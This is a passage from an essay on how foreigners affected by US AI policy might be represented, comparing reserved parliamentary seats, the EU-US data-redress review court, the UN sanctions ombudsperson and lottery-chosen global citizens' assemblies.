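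The rule on refusals would matter more than the seats themselves. If 18 of the 22 proxy representatives (81.8%) asked to vote, at least the same share of the 435 American members, or 356, would have to vote to refuse. If all 22 asked, all 435 would have to refuse, so a single sympathetic American member could let them vote. The House seems very unlikely to agree to this.

Voting seats for foreigners would also almost certainly need a constitutional amendment, because under the Constitution the people of the states choose the members of the House. An amendment takes two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. Seats without a vote would be easier to create. The House already has six such members, who represent Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and four other territories. They can speak, introduce bills and vote in committee, but they can't vote on the final passage of a bill.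 This arrangement is close to Bentham's plan of 1822.

The history of non-voting delegates in the US House is not encouraging. In 1993 the House let them vote on amendments, but required a second vote without them whenever their votes had decided the result. Their votes therefore could not change the outcome, though their speeches might have. The Treaty of New Echota of 1835 entitled the Cherokee Nation to a delegate. The Nation named one in 2019, but the House had still not seated her when a committee held a hearing on the matter in 2022. People in other countries should not expect a voting seat soon when American citizens with a signed treaty have been unable to get a non-voting one.

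### Would a powerful country agree?

Blatter relies on reciprocity to persuade states to join. In earlier extensions of the vote, existing voters were asked to share power for moral reasons or uncertain benefits, whereas his scheme would give them a vote abroad in return. Beckman, in *Power, representation and the demos in transnational democracy*, doubts that the exchange is equal, because parliaments differ in power. If Britain and the United States each reserved 5% of seats for the other's citizens, Americans would elect about 33 members of the House of Commons, which can bring down a government. Britons would elect about 22 members of the House of Representatives, which shares lawmaking with the Senate and the president and cannot remove a president by itself.

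The countries also differ in power, which gives the stronger one an advantage when they negotiate over whether to have a scheme at all. Scherz notes in *Does transnational voting increase national sovereignty or democracy?* that if states must consent, each of the most influential ones can veto the project, and that a European version without France and Germany would be futile. For AI, the United States is the country that could defeat a scheme by staying out. Americans have some reason to want a say in South Korea, whose government regulates firms that make memory chips for AI, but many would see little point in electing members of Kenya's parliament.

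In the latest version, the imbalance is deliberate. *Reconciling Centres and Peripheries in Europe* (Blatter and Schulz 2026) proposes that voters in each country pick, at every national election, up to five other countries in which they want a vote. The five countries picked most often would each give that country special seats in their parliament, for instance two, with full voting rights. Nearly everyone would pick Germany and France and few would pick Estonia, so the parliaments of powerful states would gain the most foreign members. With two seats for each of the 26 other EU countries, the German parliament might gain 52 members. If as few as 80 democracies joined a worldwide scheme and all picked the United States, the House of Representatives would gain 160.

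Blatter and Schulz offer two reasons for powerful states to accept this: the foreign members would warn them of trouble in other countries, and their presence would lend some legitimacy to a dominant position. The second reason should worry outsiders, because 22 foreign members could make it look as if other countries had been consulted even if the Americans regularly outvoted them. Blatter and Schulz also suggest that weaker European states give up their vetoes in the European Council in return for seats in Berlin and Paris, but Kenya has no such veto to offer the United States.

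Luciano Bardi thinks the politicians who would have to start the process have no motive to do so. In *The Catch-22 of transnational democratic integration*, he argues that they would have to find candidates and fund campaigns abroad, and could no longer conveniently blame foreigners, while the rewards would be mostly symbolic. He thinks a scheme between two similar countries is more likely to succeed and might then spread.

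Blatter replies that politicians are not all alike. Members of parliament who already speak for foreigners would gain if those foreigners could vote for them. Politicians also change sides for unexpected reasons. Some nationalists, for example, came to support dual citizenship when they discovered that it allowed the state to strip terrorists of one nationality and deport them. The scheme might also divide populists, who would probably like a new way to challenge elites, from nationalists, who would hate to see foreigners in parliament.

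This shows that someone might support the scheme, but not that enough people would. In the United States, creating the 22 seats would take an amendment, which needs support from both parties. A party that expected to win most of the seats would have a strong motive to support the amendment, but the other party would have an equally strong motive to block it.

Blatter and Schulz also require participating countries to be committed to representative democracy and to have the institutions for it. That makes sense for a system of elections, since a dictator would pick the country's candidates. But it leaves out China and many poorer countries, including the people whose own governments are least likely to speak for them honestly.

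### Equal members, or useful outsiders?

Several commentators object to the seats in principle. Scherz argues that democracy is a practice among equals, and that people with fewer representatives per person, or with representatives who need permission to vote, are not equals. Blatter answers that equality can mean treating people in proportion to what they are due. He considers weaker representation fair for people in partner states because only some of a state's laws affect them, while its residents live under nearly all of them. He adds that everyone keeps their first-class citizenship and gains one or more second-class ones.

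In the House example, with one member per 360 million outsiders and one per 760,000 Americans, an American's vote would carry about 470 times the weight of an outsider's. That ratio might be roughly right for a Korean bank clerk who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe, but it is plainly wrong for a family living where American forces use AI to choose targets. Proportional equality is a reasonable principle, but a fixed number of seats cannot apply it to people with such different stakes. Registration would help only if the people with the most to lose were the most likely to sign up.

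Rainer Bauböck's *In Defence of Adhocery* distinguishes making a decision from authorising the people who make it. He argues that only permanent members of a community should choose its government, so outsiders should not elect members of a national parliament. He thinks outsiders are still entitled to consideration, to delegates in the debate, or even to a veto, depending on how badly a policy would hurt them. He prefers arrangements built for a particular problem, such as a joint assembly of Greek and German legislators during the euro crisis, because nobody can know far in advance whom a proposal will affect.

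A possible veto is more power than Blatter offers, and it would go to the people with the strongest claim. The weakness of special arrangements is that they take time to set up. Nobody could have convened a joint assembly in time for the June order, but members who already held seats could at least have started asking questions the next morning.

In *Reciprocal Representation of the Unaffected?*, Michael Frazer supports the exchange of members but would give the seats to people whom a decision does not affect, because they can judge it impartially. He suggests that Indians and Pakistanis might take a turn at drawing the border in Ireland. Where two countries constantly affect each other, he argues, they should instead build a common parliament with equal votes, as the EU has done. He insists on reciprocity because he thinks outsiders who rule others without being open to the same treatment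 are behaving like colonisers.

Impartial members could be useful in some disputes about AI. A Kenyan has no stake in whether a data centre goes to Virginia or Texas, and might see the merits more clearly than either state's representatives. But Frazer's plan does nothing for outsiders who say a decision harms them, and someone with no stake in the access rules for Mythos 5 would represent the analyst in Seoul poorly. Bauböck points out that elections are also an odd way to find impartial people, and that choosing them by lot would avoid the impression that they speak for a constituency.

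It is uncertain how much difference foreign members would make in a parliament. Koenig-Archibugi reports that Jon Elster reviewed historical arrangements in which groups voted for one another's representatives, and found that they rarely reduced conflict. Koenig-Archibugi is still fairly hopeful, because foreign members would bring information that a parliament lacks, and legislators who have to defend a policy in front of the people it hurts may be embarrassed to sound selfish. After arguing in public that a policy is fair to everyone, they may feel obliged to make it a little fairer.

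### How well do voters speak for non-voters?

No country has tried Blatter's seats, so the best evidence on proxies comes from people who live in a country but cannot legally vote there. In *Representation by proxy?*, Belschner, Faleide and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27,465 citizens and 1,185 national politicians in 14 countries to find out whether others represent two such groups, migrants and people below voting age.

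They considered two ways this could happen. One, which they call mechanical, works if voters or politicians happen to want the same things as the excluded group. The other, solidarity, works if voters or politicians believe the group deserves representation. The mechanical route is a version of Whately's doctrine that a survey can test.

Both groups had some preferences that neither the general electorate nor politicians shared. This was less of a problem for young people, because voters aged 18 to 25 wanted similar things, but no group of voters matched migrants without a vote in this way. Citizens and politicians also largely thought that children, young people and future generations deserved representation equal to that of adult citizens, but did not think the same of migrants. Belschner and colleagues conclude that proxy representation is a weak alternative to the vote, especially for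 migrants.

This is consistent with Dulany's argument. A 19-year-old voter was recently 17, and most 17-year-olds will soon be voting, so the two have much in common. But few voters expect ever to become migrants without a vote.

People outside the country seem likely to do even worse than migrants. Migrants live and work alongside voters, pay the same taxes and can visit a politician's office. If that contact does not lead voters and politicians to share migrants' preferences or think them deserving, there is little reason to expect it of them for people in Nairobi, whom American voters never meet.

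The inference has gaps, though. Some hostility to migrants comes from competition for housing, jobs and public services, and people abroad do not compete for American housing. Voters who resent a migrant next door may be willing to protect a nurse in Kenya, particularly if they lose nothing by it. Preferences about a host country's domestic policies may also be a poor guide to preferences about AI. Kenyans and Americans may largely agree on whether a chatbot should give safe medical advice, but they almost certainly disagree on who should get Mythos 5 first.

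The surveys also measured the opinions of voters and politicians, not the performance of anyone whose job was to speak for migrants. They are good evidence against leaving outsiders to the goodwill of American voters, which is roughly what happens now. They provide much less evidence about a representative whom outsiders could elect and dismiss. Such a representative would not need American voters to share the outsiders' preferences, but would still need American legislators to listen. Most of the politicians surveyed in the 14 countries did not think migrants deserved an equal voice.

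## Ombudspersons and advocates for foreigners

An ombudsperson handles one complaint at a time and needs only enough power to investigate it and get a remedy, whereas a representative in a legislature has to win votes. Sweden's parliament created the first such office in 1809. Boudou counts ombudspersons among the first steps a state could take towards representing outsiders, but most of them serve insiders. The European Ombudsman, for example, takes complaints about EU institutions from people who are citizens of the EU or live there, so the nurse in Nairobi could not complain to it about a European agency.

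Two offices hear outsiders on matters of national security. One, in Washington, serves Europeans who suspect that American intelligence agencies have misused their data. The other, at the United Nations, serves people on the Security Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list. These offices are the nearest precedents for AI, because a government that restricts a powerful model or gives one to its soldiers will usually cite security and keep its evidence secret.

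### Six powers

The table lists the powers an ombudsperson might hold, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows how each would apply to the order of 12 June, which cut off the Korean organisations' access to Mythos 5.

| Power | What an ombudsperson could have done in June | How the Commerce Department could have got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints | Passed on the Koreans' protest | Left it unanswered |
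| See secret files | Read the intelligence behind the order | Withheld the important documents |
| Publish | Told the public whether the evidence justified cutting off Korea | Classified the findings |
| Recommend | Proposed restoring access for the Korea Internet & Security Agency | Refused |
| Delay | Suspended the order for organisations with a good record | Declared an emergency |
| Order | Restored access | Appealed, or had the office abolished |

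An office can hold a strong power and lack a weaker one. An official who has the power to order a remedy but not to publish can help a complainant who never finds out about it. An official who cannot see the files can make little use of her other powers, because she cannot tell which complaints are justified.

### The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson

EU law generally bars companies from sending personal data to a country that does not protect it about as well as the EU does. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, used this rule against Facebook after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the first agreement on data transfers to the United States.

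The next agreement, Privacy Shield, came with an ombudsperson, a post held by an under secretary of state. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to the European Commission in July 2016 and attached a memorandum describing the new office. Europeans complained through an authority at home, and the ombudsperson raised their complaints with the intelligence agencies. Complainants then learned only that the agencies had either obeyed the law or corrected any breach, without learning which.

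Much of Privacy Shield consisted of letters between American departments. Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data* points out that the letters described what the agencies already did and contained no commitments about the future.

Schrems won again in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2020), usually known as *Schrems II*. The Court of Justice of the European Union found two faults with the ombudsperson. Her independence was in doubt because she reported to the secretary of state and had no special protection from dismissal. The court also found nothing to show that she could bind the agencies. The American government had promised that they would correct any violation she detected, but the promise came with no legal safeguard that Europeans could rely on.

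The judges assessed the ombudsperson's office by its design, much as the five questions assess consultations, and did not need to show that the ombudsperson had mishandled anyone's complaint. They concluded that the European Commission should not have relied on the office when it declared American protection adequate.

### A review court and a special advocate

Ordinary American courts could not easily fill the gap, because a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, and people under secret surveillance usually can't prove that anyone is watching them. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, explain that this obstacle led the American government to create a new redress procedure inside the executive branch. Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 set up the procedure, which has five steps.

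1. A person complains to a public authority at home, which forwards the complaint to Washington. The complainant need not prove that any surveillance took place.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the director of national intelligence, investigates. If an agency has broken certain American laws, the officer orders a remedy and the agency must comply.
3. The complainant receives a fixed reply, that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to an order for a remedy.
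4. The complainant or an intelligence agency may then apply to the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department. Three judges hear the case and choose a special advocate to argue for the complainant's interests.
5. If the judges disagree with the officer, they substitute their own decision, which binds the agencies. A complainant who applied for the review receives another fixed reply.

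This addresses both faults the European judges found. The officer and the court can give orders, and the attorney general may remove a judge only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity.

The special advocate is the closest thing in American government to a proxy representative for outsiders. Under the Department of Justice's *Appointment of Special Advocates*, the attorney general appoints at least two advocates for renewable two-year terms. They must be experienced lawyers who have not worked for the executive branch in the previous two years. They hold security clearances, so they can read classified material that the complainant never sees. They can argue before the judges about the facts, the law and what the complainant stands to lose. They can also send the complainant questions, though the answers go through an office of the Department of Justice.

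Advocates can tell the complainant almost nothing, because the Department of Justice's *28 CFR 201.11* (2022) forbids them to give anyone access to protected information, including anything that would tend to reveal whether the complainant was under surveillance.

The secrecy goes further when an intelligence agency applies for review. The Department of Justice still appoints an advocate, but its *28 CFR 201.6* (2022) bars the court from telling the complainant that the review exists. Suppose a Dutch journalist complains, and the officer finds a violation and orders an agency to delete her messages. The agency applies to the court, an advocate defends the journalist's interests, and the agency wins. She only ever receives the first letter, which would have read the same if the officer had found no violation.

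The fixed reply is justified because without it a foreign spy could complain just to find out whether the Americans were watching him. But it also keeps the journalist from learning whether her complaint succeeded, so she cannot judge her advocate, whom she did not choose and cannot dismiss. As a proxy, the advocate is very well informed but hardly accountable to the journalist.

The order also limits who may complain and about what. The attorney general decides which states qualify, and must find that including them would advance American national interests. By 2024 the list covered the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, but not South Korea or Kenya. A complaint must also allege a violation of American law, so the officer cannot correct surveillance that harms a foreigner but is legal in the United States.

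### One complaint in two years

Complainants cannot check the system, so someone else has to. The executive order encourages the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog that advises the president and Congress, to review it every year and publish what it can. The procedure opened in July 2023. In November 2025, the board reported that the officer had received one qualifying complaint and was still working on it, so the board had nothing to assess (PCLOB, 2025).

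So the review court had not yet decided a case, and no special advocate had argued for anyone. The small number of complaints is not evidence that Europeans are content, because people rarely know that an intelligence agency has their data, and a reply that reveals nothing gives them little reason to complain. The possibility of a complaint may still make agencies more careful, but nobody outside the agencies can observe whether it does.

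On 21 January 2025, a White House official told Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They did not resign, and the president removed them. This left the five-seat board with one member and no quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

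LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ordered the board to take them back. The appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges reasoned that the law creating the board does not restrict the president's power to remove its members. Courts sometimes infer such a restriction for officials who decide cases, but the board only analyses and advises. Under this reasoning, ombudspersons who can only make recommendations may be easier to remove, as well as easier to ignore.

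The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to rule on a similar dismissal. On 13 November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the court to protect the board's independence. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reports that four days later a panel heard argument about removals from two "obscure government boards". The privacy board was probably one of them.

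### Can a president take the court away?

In the similar case of *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court on 29 June 2026 upheld the president's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission and held that Congress may not protect the commissioners from removal at will. Schrems's organisation, noyb, responded the same day with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), and extended the argument to the review court in a letter to the European Commission (noyb, 2026).

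1. The review court belongs to the executive branch.
2. Under *Slaughter*, Congress cannot create an independent body within the executive branch.
3. What Congress cannot create by statute, a president cannot create by an internal order.
4. So the review court is not independent.

Christakis and his co-authors reject the third step. They argue that the Supreme Court was protecting the president from limits imposed by Congress, and that a president who limits himself gives up no power to Congress. They cite *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which the justices treated a Justice Department regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor as binding while it remained in force. They also dispute the second step as it applies here, because the majority in *Slaughter* did not settle the position of officials who act as judges and left in place older rulings that allow protection for lower-ranking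 officers.

Christakis and colleagues seem to have the better argument about what *Slaughter* means. But noyb also objects that the president can change the executive order whenever he likes, an objection that does not depend on *Slaughter*. Christakis and colleagues reply that the department could repeal its regulation only through a public procedure and with stated reasons. Watergate makes that less reassuring, because in October 1973 Nixon had the first special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, dismissed in breach of the regulation that protected him. A judge later ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return. Intense public protest forced Nixon to accept a successor, but similar protest over a Dutch journalist's messages is hard to imagine.

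The government could leave the judges alone and still stop a foreign state's people from complaining. The order allows the attorney general to remove the state from the qualifying list, "effective immediately", on finding that its place there no longer serves American national interests.

The financial stakes discourage this. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 organisations had joined the current transfer agreement by November 2026. Christakis and his co-authors add that the safeguards against surveillance also support transfers made under private contracts, so losing them could stop far more transfers than those covered by the agreement. Europeans have an advocate in Washington because their judges can interrupt data transfers that American companies need.

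Those judges have not yet given their final view of the new arrangement. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement, arguing in part that the review court was not an independent tribunal. The General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, relying on what Engadget's *European court rules in favor* quotes as "several safeguards and conditions" around the appointment and work of the American judges. BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* notes that the European Commission can keep reviewing the agreement as American law changes.

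Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the review court, specifically the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges and its lack of a statutory basis. The other two challenge the bulk collection of data. On 19 November 2026 he was still waiting for a ruling, and Schrems was preparing a separate challenge based on *Slaughter*. Europe's data protection authorities have also asked the Commission to look again. Their chair wrote in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026) that independent supervision is a key element of adequate protection. A Commission official told Duball's conference audience that *Slaughter* mainly concerns the commercial half of the agreement, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, rather than government surveillance.

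### The UN Ombudsperson and the Al-Qaida list

The United Nations adopted a different design after a similar dispute. In October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its Al-Qaida list, and governments froze his assets. At first only a state could ask the committee to remove someone, and any of its 15 members could block the request.

Kadi went to court in Europe, and in 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation that froze his assets, because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a chance to answer it. European governments had to choose between disobeying their own court and disobeying the Security Council. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson for people on the list, but she could only collect information and set out the arguments, and a single Council member could still keep Kadi listed. In 2010 the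 EU's General Court also ruled for him and found the new office inadequate.

In June 2011 the Security Council changed what happens by default when the ombudsperson recommends taking someone off the sanctions list. The ombudsperson now gathers information from governments for about four months, then spends about two more questioning the petitioner and writing a report, and can extend both periods. She asks whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If she recommends keeping the person on the list, the sanctions stay. If she recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering her report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they don't all agree, a member who wants to keep the sanctions may refer the question to the Security Council, and the sanctions continue while the Council decides.

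One member used to be enough to keep a person on the list, but now all 15 members of the committee must agree. The change resembles the step from L1 to L2 on the Democracy Levels, where a proposal takes effect unless somebody stops it. A permanent member determined to keep someone listed might still try to get around this requirement through the referral, because the Council's ordinary voting rules apply there and give the five permanent members a veto.

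The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after adding him. By the early 2020s the office had completed roughly 90 cases, and nearly three-quarters had ended with removal. The committee had not overturned any of the office's recommendations, and nobody had referred one to the Council. The office receives only a handful of new petitions a year, so more recent cases are unlikely to have changed the proportion of removals much.

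Some of those people might have come off the list anyway. Governments had added many names hastily after September 2001, and people with hopeless cases may not apply. Still, this is better evidence of influence than most consultations produce, because the petitioners had been on the list for years, the committee could have removed them at any time, and it did so after an outsider examined the file.

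The office has serious weaknesses. The ombudsperson cannot compel a government to hand over intelligence and relies on voluntary arrangements with individual states. Successive ombudspersons have complained that they work on consultants' contracts within the UN bureaucracy, which is hard to reconcile with independence. After one left in 2017, the post stayed empty for almost a year. The office covers only the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on the UN's other sanctions lists must use a weaker office called the focal point.

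| | US review court and advocate | UN Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The attorney general appoints both, and can remove judges only for cause | The secretary-general appoints the ombudsperson, on a short contract |
| Access | The judges and the advocate read the classified record | States choose what to share |
| Default | A decision binds the agencies at once | A recommendation to remove takes effect unless the committee or the Council stops it |
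| Revocability | One government can end the system | The Security Council can end the office, and a permanent member can veto its renewal |

On paper, the American system is more accessible and has more formal power, but the UN office has a record of results. One likely reason is that its petitioners know they are on a sanctions list, and can use their bank accounts again when the office succeeds. Kadi had also litigated for years, whereas a European who only suspects surveillance has little to litigate about. The UN office is also harder to abolish, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. No single state can abolish it in the middle of its mandate, but the Security Council must renew it every few years.

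### Complaints about AI

The UN model fits one kind of AI decision quite well. When the American government restored Mythos 5 to "trusted" institutions on 26 June, it in effect kept a list. The Korea Internet & Security Agency knew it was not on the list, could explain what it had used the model for, and could have shown an investigator its security record. An ombudsperson could examine such a case much as the UN office examined Kadi's. A recommendation to grant access could then take effect after a fixed period unless senior officials rejected it in writing.

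The American government could fairly object that mistakes about access to AI can be harder to reverse than the UN office's mistakes. The committee can put a name back on the list, although some money may have moved in the meantime. But if an ombudsperson lets the wrong organisation use a model that finds flaws in software, ending its access later will not undo any attacks. This is a reason to keep restrictions in place during an investigation, as the UN does, but it does not justify refusing to investigate.

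Speed is a harder problem. The UN procedure takes most of a year, while the Commerce Department partly reversed its decision in two weeks. An investigation that began on 12 June would barely have collected its first documents by then, and the Koreans needed two weeks' notice more than a good report the following spring. Neither the American nor the UN office can suspend a decision while it investigates a complaint, and for access to AI that power may matter more than the power to order a remedy at the end.

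Many harms from AI have no obvious complainant. Suppose clinics in Kenya ask a chatbot 200,000 questions a month about drug doses in Swahili, and it gets one in a thousand wrong, or 200 a month. If nurses notice one error in ten and complain about one in five of those, an ombudsperson receives four complaints a month. They look like isolated mistakes, and the company can correct each one without learning that its model is worse in Swahili than in English.

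Executive Order 14086 would handle this badly, because it defines a remedy as something that redresses a violation "regarding a specific complainant". By contrast, the World Bank's Inspection Panel, set up in 1993, hears complaints from groups of people who say a Bank project has harmed them, and the European Ombudsman can open an inquiry without any complaint. An ombudsperson with both powers could test the chatbot in Swahili herself without waiting for the nurse to notice.

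An ombudsperson would still need a standard to apply. The Inspection Panel asks whether the Bank followed its own policies, and the American officer asks whether an agency broke American law. An ombudsperson for AI could hold a company to its published safety promises, but most companies have promised people abroad very little about who gets a model or on what terms. If the June order was lawful, an official who could only enforce existing rules would have had to tell the Koreans that nobody had broken any, so outsiders would first need rights that such an official could enforce.

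Military use combines all of these difficulties. A family that loses its house to an air strike may not know that software helped choose the target. The files are secret, the attack may have been legal under American law, and no remedy can reverse it. Complaints come after the strike, so only a say in the decision beforehand could protect the family.

An advocate can act before anyone complains. Since 2015 the secret American court that approves some surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties in new or important cases before it rules. A department deciding who may use an AI model, or how the armed forces may use it, could similarly let someone with a security clearance argue for the people abroad whom the decision would affect. On 11 June, such an advocate could have read the intelligence and asked why the order had to cover a Korean public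 agency. But the department would probably choose the advocate, and with no client to consult, she would have to decide for herself what the analyst in Seoul and the nurse in Nairobi wanted her to say.

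## Global mini-publics and whom they can speak for

An advocate who has no client to consult could ask a mini-public instead. Suppose organisers drew 100 people by lot from the whole world, gave them several weeks to study American AI policy, and asked for their views. One of them might be much like the nurse in Nairobi. But nobody would have elected the 100, and the nurse would probably never hear their names, so any claim they have to speak for her must come from the lottery.

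### The argument from lot

1. If everyone has an equal chance of selection, the choice favours nobody.
2. A large enough group chosen this way resembles the population in age, income, outlook and so on.
3. Given evidence, time and discussion, its members reach better judgments than they started with.
4. So their conclusions are close to what the whole population would think if everyone could do the same.
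5. So whoever decides should treat those conclusions as the population's considered view.

Voters authorise the person they elect, but a nurse authorises nobody when a lottery picks a shopkeeper in Mombasa for a global citizens' assembly. His views are only evidence of what people like her might think after studying the matter.

Supporters often compare mini-publics to juries. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020), in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, point out that courts trust lay jurors to reach a reflective judgment after hearing advocates on both sides. The comparison supports the third premise but not the second. A judge would dismiss a juror who stood to gain from the verdict, but a mini-public on AI is supposed to include people with something at stake.

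### Why a lottery and not a world election?

John Dryzek, André Bächtiger and Karolina Milewicz proposed a global citizens' assembly in 2011 as an alternative to an elected world parliament. *The Global Climate Assembly*, by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, summarises their reasons. The United States would resist a rival to its own elected institutions, and China, which holds no competitive national elections, would see a world election as a threat. Such different societies would struggle to agree on an electoral system, and each elected member would have too many constituents to answer to. Choosing members by lottery avoids these problems, and members chosen this way have less reason to press their own country's interests.

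Vlerick reports in *Towards Global Cooperation* that the 2011 paper also warned that people would use a world election to pass judgment on their national governments. Vlerick adds that people chosen by lot might do better than diplomats because they have no office to keep and have usually promised nothing. Politicians who make a sacrifice today for a benefit in 30 years risk losing the next election, and dictators risk being overthrown. Negotiators also arrive having promised their public a particular solution.

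Vlerick's argument fits problems such as climate change, where every country gains if all make a sacrifice. Some AI problems are like this. If companies in several countries are cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of one another, everyone might be better off if they all slowed down. Access to Mythos 5 is different, because some Americans gain an advantage from having a tool that others lack. An assembly could still say what would be fair, but it could not tell the American government that sharing the model was in its long-term interest unless that were true.

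The first reason for a lottery also suggests a weakness. The US government may tolerate a global assembly more readily than an elected parliament because an assembly threatens it less, but for the same reason the assembly will probably have less influence.

The 2020 proposal on genome editing gives a more detailed design. At least 100 people would meet for a week or more, question experts and advocates, talk in small groups with facilitators, and write a report. They would consider whether the world needs common principles and leave the local application of those principles to each country. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues argue that such an assembly would build public confidence in rules that no elected world body can make, bring expert knowledge together with public values, and provide considered advice from people not already committed to a side. They also think it would represent the poor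 better than the present mix of campaign groups, most of which come from wealthy countries. The report, which they call "a first draft of informed global public opinion", would have no legal force.

### What 100 people can resemble

The world has about 8.3 billion people, of whom about 345 million live in the United States. An assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 35 members from India and China combined and about 4 from the United States.

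A country of 10 million people has a 0.12% chance of filling each of the 100 places. The chance that it fills none is 0.9988 to the power of 100, or about 89%, so it has only about an 11% chance of having anyone in the assembly. Roughly half the world's countries have smaller populations than that. Kenya has about an even chance of getting a place and South Korea slightly less, and more than a quarter of draws would include nobody from either country.

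The table shows what larger assemblies would change. The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error for a question on which opinion is evenly split.

| Members | Expected Americans | Chance of any place for a country of 10 million | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 11% | 10 points |
| 500 | 21 | 45% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 42 | 70% | 3 points |
| 5,000 | about 210 | over 99% | 1 point |

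If 60 of 100 members support a proposal, support among people worldwide who had been through the same process might be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The margin of error is much wider for subgroups. For sub-Saharan Africa, which would have about 16 members, it is about 25 points.

Given these figures, some claims for lotteries look careless. Global Challenges Foundation's *Cosmopolitan Deliberative e-Democracy* (2018) describes a plan to draw 1,000 people a year, which "would ensure a statistically perfect representation of the world population". But a country of 10 million would have no member in three draws out of ten. In *Global Citizens’ Assemblies*, Bummel, Curato and colleagues (2025) quote a scholar named Pope, who thinks that even 500 members would hardly be enough and that a plausible sample needs more than 5,000 people. They reply that nobody could run a real discussion on that scale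 and any workable assembly will be an approximation.

How much it matters that a country has no members in an assembly depends on the question. A Tanzanian could describe a chatbot's mistakes in Swahili as well as a Kenyan could. But a Japanese member is a poor substitute for a Korean one if the question is which countries the United States should trust with Mythos 5.

The margins are also calculated as if everyone invited accepts. If half the world worries about AI, and 10% of the worried accept an invitation but only 5% of the others do, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Quotas for age, sex and country will not correct this, though a quota for attitudes to AI would, provided people answer honestly. Organisers also have no world register to draw names from, and Bummel and colleagues note that about a third of people do not use the internet. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate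 chose places on the map by lottery and then relied on local hosts to find candidates.

Quotas make the second premise more accurate but the first less accurate. If few elderly women volunteer, those who do are far more likely to get a place than young men who volunteer. That seems a reasonable trade, since an equal chance of getting one of 100 places is only about 1 in 83 million, which is worth very little.

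### Assemblies, polls and linked panels

Organisers who want a larger sample usually have to accept less discussion. Members of the 2021 Global Assembly deliberated for 68 hours over 11 weeks, according to De Pryck and colleagues. Linked national panels, in which separate groups in many countries use the same briefing and vote on the same questions, may meet for only a day. The best-known series of these panels, World Wide Views, began in 2009 with about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussing global warming. Bummel and colleagues count 28 locations for the series in 2012 and 75 in 2015.

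| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll | Linked national panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 to 150 | Usually several hundred | About 100 in each country |
| Depth | 68 hours for the 2021 Global Assembly | Usually a weekend | One day for World Wide Views |
| Cost | About $1 million for the 2021 Global Assembly, held online | High in person, because hundreds must travel, and much lower online | Divided among national organisers |
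| Result | Recommendations that members write together | Opinions before and after discussion | Votes that can be compared across countries |

The 2021 figure comes to about $10,000 per member. Meeting in person would add the cost of flights, hotels and visas, and some members might be refused visas. In Science in Public's *Why plumbers and teachers should have a say on designer babies*, Dryzek has conceded that there is a big difference between what is ideal and what is affordable.

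Linked panels would give the American government a much better estimate of Kenyan opinion than a global assembly could, because a sample of 100 Kenyans has a margin of error of 10 points and a single Kenyan gives no usable estimate. But the members of each panel would talk only to one another, so no American would have to explain to a Korean the June order or why the Americans feared releasing the model. The panels would also last only a day, and Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues say that people normally need at least two or three days to learn about an issue and settle on a view. De Pryck and colleagues report that one researcher doubted whether World Wide Views was truly deliberative, and that another evaluation found its 2009 round had limited effect on policy.

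Deliberative polls fall between the two. They show how opinions change, which is useful to a company choosing between known options, and AI companies have used them. But the organisers choose the questions. If the questionnaire omits the nurse's main complaint, the results may not include it, even if she raises it in her small group.

I would expect a decision with hard trade-offs, such as who gets a dangerous model first, to gain most from an assembly.

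 Linked panels seem better suited to showing a government how far its own public agrees with everyone else's.

### Should everyone have the same chance?

An assembly chosen by lottery from all humanity represents humanity as a whole, not specifically the people an American decision affects most. A man in Lyon who uses AI to write birthday poems has the same chance of a place as someone living where American forces use AI to choose targets.

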